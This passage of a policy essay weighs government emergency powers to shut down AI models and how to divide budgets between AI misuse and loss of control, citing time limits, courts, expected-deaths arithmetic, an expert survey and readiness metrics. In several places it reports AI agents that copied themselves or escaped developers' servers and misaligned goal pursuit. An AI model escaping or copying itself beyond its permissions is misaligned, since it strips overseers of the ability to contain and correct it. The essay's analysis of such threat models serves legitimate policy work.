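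Stopping a model also affects its users. Anthropic says it had deployed the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. A hospital that relies on a model to read scans could lose it without warning. Rozenshtein adds that an order against foreign nationals may lock out the researchers who could repair the fault. A government that shuts down a whole data centre also cuts off customers unconnected to the emergency.

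Finally, companies may report less if a report can lead to a shutdown. This would make it harder to control AI systems, more than it would make it harder to prevent attacks, because police have other ways to find a terrorist, whereas officials have few other ways to learn about an AI agent inside a laboratory.

These are good reasons to limit a shutdown power, but weaker reasons not to have one. The government issued the June order without any law on AI shutdowns. It used a power that nobody had intended for this purpose, so nobody had written limits into it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process, and Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. But a new statute would help less than they hope if it left the old powers in place, because a president who found the new process inconvenient could send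 another export letter.

### Time limits, courts and legislatures

California's proposal has the most developed safeguards. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing the Turkish agency Anadolu) reports that officials could act only on strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that people might well lose control of a system. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to lift it once the imminent danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and publish updated guidance.

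The mention of losing control matters because no current law in the table of invented cases has that trigger. The agent that copied itself would probably meet it even if it hurt no one. But CalMatters describes the power as applying to companies that refuse to contain their systems. A developer may be willing but unable to stop a model running on someone else's servers, so a bill should also name cloud companies.

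Britain's act is a better guide on time limits. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of ministers presenting them. Ministers can make new ones, but they have to justify them again. In the United States, by contrast, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can end it only with a resolution that the president can veto, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of each chamber.

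A fixed expiry date for an emergency order matters more after a control failure than after misuse. If the misuse relied on a jailbreak, testers can retry it, and the order can end once the fix works. But nobody can prove that every copy of an escaped model is gone, so an order that ends "when the danger has passed" could continue for years. If orders expired after thirty days and each renewal required a new vote and new evidence, officials would have to explain what they were still looking for.

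Courts can help with both, but they need evidence to review. A judge should get it in writing within a day or two, and in private if it contains weapons information or an unrepaired flaw. An independent test by an AI safety institute would carry more weight than a competitor's demonstration. Rozenshtein reports that the "trusted partner" in June was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power. The order should also require the company to keep an encrypted copy of the model, since investigators may need it.

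Governments can do some of this before they agree on a shutdown law. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends contingency plans that let officials act quickly in particular AI scenarios. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh advise keeping human takeover, rollback and shutdown possible wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. In their assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling how AI is deployed and what it has permission to do.

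## Setting priorities when the two dangers compete for money and staff

Governments have limited budgets to pay for testing laboratories, duty desks and the staff to enforce a shutdown order. They seldom explain how they divide money between guarding against mass-casualty harm and against loss of control, so most of the debate has been among researchers. Some would spend first on preventing human extinction, some on making society more resilient in general, and some on capacity that both dangers require. Each group claims its preferred spending would help against both dangers, and much of the dispute is about whose claim is right.

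### Extinction first

Barnett and Scher (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the fullest case for giving extinction risk priority in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They expect AI systems to surpass people in every important activity, possibly this decade, and they regard human extinction as the likely result because developers can't inspect or reliably shape such systems' goals. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They favor using it for a halt that might last decades, but they mainly ask that governments have the option.

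Barnett and Scher's best argument is that safeguards against extinction have to be in place beforehand. After a chemical attack, a government can buy more antidotes and prepare better for the next one. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and rival states can't improvise a way to monitor each other's computing power during a crisis. Barnett and Scher add that the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism. They rate the risk of misuse as low in a world with an Off Switch and a halt, and as high under today's light regulation.

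That rating seems too generous. If every company stopped training new models, a poisoner could still use one he had already downloaded, and hospitals would have no more antidotes than before. The case for putting extinction first also depends on how likely loss of control is, and Barnett and Scher mostly refer readers to other work on that question. They acknowledge that an Off Switch would be hard to build, would delay AI's benefits and could serve an authoritarian government. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely might still pay for the part of the Off Switch that stops a single runaway system. Barnett and Scher say many people support that part, but consider it insufficient by itself.

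### Resilience first

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, starts from a different forecast. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people still in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system disastrously defies its developer's or user's intentions, by far the most speculative danger they discuss.

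They call a risk "speculative" when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could help settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, further observation can't resolve the uncertainty in a forecast that nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade.

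They favor spending on resilience because it is useful even if the forecasts are wrong. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder with or without AI. Better security for hospitals and power grids would obstruct both criminals and misaligned AI systems. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restricting companies gains only a few months, since freely downloadable models soon catch up with the best ones.

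Events in 2026 gave their view mixed support. They had predicted that a system that followed its instructions recklessly would fail in minor tasks, and its operators would then shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, but only after an early warning and a failed repair. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defence can keep up in biology, where they think weapons are much easier to make than to defend against.

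Resilience is also hard to deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government is bad at these things. An order to one company is quicker, which helps explain why officials find it tempting.

The asteroid comparison supports some spending on loss of control. Astronomers resolved the doubt about YR4 by observing it more, and a government that considers runaway AI speculative has a similar reason to pay for testers. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, however AI develops.

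### Capacity that serves both

That overlap is the main argument that governments can put off choosing. *Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, starts from a real possibility that within ten years AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It argues that the institutions to govern such systems will take years to build, so governments can't wait until the systems exist to start. Mengesha and colleagues reached a similar view from their pilot, in which coordination came first under most attitudes to risk.

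People who disagree about much else can support this kind of spending. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but says their policy conclusions may be correct.

Capacity that helps with both dangers, such as a duty office and a testing laboratory, is a good place to start, but it won't use up the whole budget. The government then has to choose whether the next £10 million buys antidotes or a way to cut off rented servers. Some measures against one danger also make the other worse. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models, competition between developers and several regulators instead of one, but acknowledge that these would make a very powerful system harder to control. Concentrating AI in a few closely watched companies might make control easier, but it would also leave many users dependent on the same models, with the same flaws.

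### The expected-deaths sum

One way to choose between two programmes that cost the same is to take the disaster each one addresses, multiply its chance of happening by the number of deaths expected if it does, and compare the results.

Programme A reduces the risk of a chemical attack that has a 1-in-100 chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 1,000. If the programme cuts the chance by a tenth, it saves 100 lives in expectation.

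Programme B reduces the chance, p, that an AI system kills all eight billion people. The reduction is only 1% of p, so the programme saves 1% × p × 8 billion expected lives, or 80 million × p. This equals the 100 expected lives that the other programme saves when p is 100 ÷ 80 million, or 1 in 800,000.

| Chance of extinction (p) | Expected lives saved by A | Expected lives saved by B |
|---|---|---|
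| 1 in 100 | 100 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 8 |

Many people find this persuasive because an official who prefers A on these numbers has to be about 99.9999% sure that extinction won't happen, and few people are that sure of anything about AI. People who also count future generations would prefer B at even lower probabilities of extinction. If extinction prevented another eight trillion lives, B would match A when the chance of extinction was about 1 in 800 million.

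Others reject this calculation because nobody can measure p. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there are no comparable records or precise model for AI risk. Estimates of p vary by orders of magnitude, and B's value varies with them.

The 1% is also a guess, and B might do harm. An official might think there is a 51% chance that B cuts the risk by 1% and a 49% chance that it raises the risk by 1%, perhaps by provoking a race between countries. The expected cut is then 0.02%, and p must be at least 1 in 16,000 for B to match A.

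A further objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses would decide every budget. Suppose Programme C reduces a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction from some other cause by 1%. It saves eight lives in expectation, fewer than A. If its supporters add eight trillion future people, it saves about 8,000, or 80 times as many as A, although nobody has learned anything new about the danger. Officials who relied on this calculation would keep moving money to whoever described the largest loss.

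Supporters of B can answer that this is a problem only if p is tiny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Even spread over the rest of the century, that is far above 1 in 800,000 a year. But critics don't accept that such a forecast measures anything.

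This calculation is more useful for finding out people's assumptions than for setting a budget. It also shows how much a cut-off matters. The British register leaves out risks expected less than once in 100,000 years. If the chances in the example are yearly, a risk just below that cut-off would make Programme B worth nearly 800 expected lives, about eight times as many as A.

### What experts and the public worry about

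The best recent evidence on how experts rank the dangers comes from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. They put the same questions to 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, and showed them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

The experts rated 24 AI risks, each covering only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, and once assuming that they added practical, cost-effective ones.

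| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |

In the version without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. The first row is mostly about misuse, the middle row covers both dangers, and the last is mostly about loss of control. The panel therefore seems slightly more worried about misuse, but the gap is small, and the 95% interval for weapons runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Conflicting goals were not among the five most popular choices.

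None of these percentages can be used as p. The top level includes both a million deaths and the end of humanity, as well as a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave much lower chances of AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%, partly because at least one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Their own panel consisted of people who study AI risks and may be more worried than most. They did not ask which countermeasures would work, so a finance ministry can use the results to compare dangers but not programmes.

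Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then said how worried they were. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People were more worried about the immediate harms in any case.

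This is good evidence against one common complaint, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its money. The present harms in the experiments were not mass-casualty attacks, and answers given just after reading a headline may not last. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, another LessWrong post, uses the study to argue that concern about one AI risk usually doesn't reduce concern about others. That may be true of voters, but an AI safety institute with a fixed number of staff can't give more time to one danger without giving less to another.

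### Conflicts that more money won't solve

The hardest conflict is over secrecy. Barnett and Scher want strong protection for both AI models and the methods used to train them, because theft would let more groups build dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor object that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. The conflict is sharpest with freely downloadable models, because a university researcher can examine one for signs of deception but a poisoner can also remove its safeguards.

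In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects a conflict between security officials, who find such models intolerable, and people who dislike the likely controls almost as much. U.S. courts would probably have a say, since Mark and Scher (2025) find in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the Constitution significantly limits the government's power to license models or classify AI research. The government has misjudged this kind of secrecy before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

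A larger budget can't quickly fix the shortage of specialists. If several government bodies get more money at once, as three British ones did in the October 2026 Budget, they may simply bid up specialists' salaries.

Testers also run out of time. Suppose ten testers have an unreleased model for ten working days, which gives them 100 days of work. Weapons tests need 60, control tests need 60 and the report needs 10, for a total of 130. If the weapons and control tests share 20 days of hacking tests, the total falls to 110, but the testers still have to drop ten days of work.

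Testers should decide what to drop based on what the developer plans to do next. If it intends to publish the model's weights, the weapons tests should come first, because nobody can recall the files afterwards. If it intends to let the model work unsupervised on the developer's own computers, the control tests are more urgent. Testers can apply this rule without agreeing on the chance of extinction, but they need the developer to be honest about its plans.

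### Signs that the capacity exists

People who disagree about which danger is greater can still agree on whether a government is ready for either. Spending and staff numbers are poor evidence of readiness, because a government can hire 100 people and still fail to answer an emergency call. The signs of readiness in this table are easier to check.

| Sign | How to measure it | A comparison from 2025 or 2026 |
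|---|---|---|
| Hours to reach a named official who can act | Call unannounced on a Sunday night, once about a poisoning and once about an escaped agent | OpenAI's notice about Medicare took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office |
| Share of exercise tasks completed on time | Outside observers write the list of tasks beforehand and score the results | Players in RAND's simulations had no list of infrastructure to disconnect first |
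| Hours to disconnect a rented server | Rent one under another name and ask the cloud company to cut it off | AISI stopped its own tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic |
| Specialists who can start within a day | List people by name, with their clearances, and count each person once | The US center had slightly over 20 staff of all kinds in late 2025 |
| Share of known faults repaired | Repeat the failed tasks in the next exercise | OpenAI's agents escaped through a server it had just rebuilt |

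Officials should report the results for each danger separately, because a combined score can hide a failure in one of them. A team that completes 13 of 20 exercise tasks scores 65%, but it may have completed all ten tasks in the outbreak and only three of the ten in the search for a runaway model. Officials should also set their targets before the exercise, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results.

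Any measure can mislead. A call centre might answer within a minute but have nobody to pass the message to, so response time should be measured until the caller reaches someone with the authority to act. Exercises can also become too easy if the same officials write them and take part in them. A government can limit this by asking another country's AI safety institute to write the scenario.

Exercises can also measure how much the two dangers compete for staff. Suppose a team completes eight of ten tasks in an outbreak exercise and seven of ten in a runaway-model exercise, held a month apart. If it then faces both on the same morning and completes eight outbreak tasks but only three runaway-model tasks, the four it no longer completes show where it is short of people.
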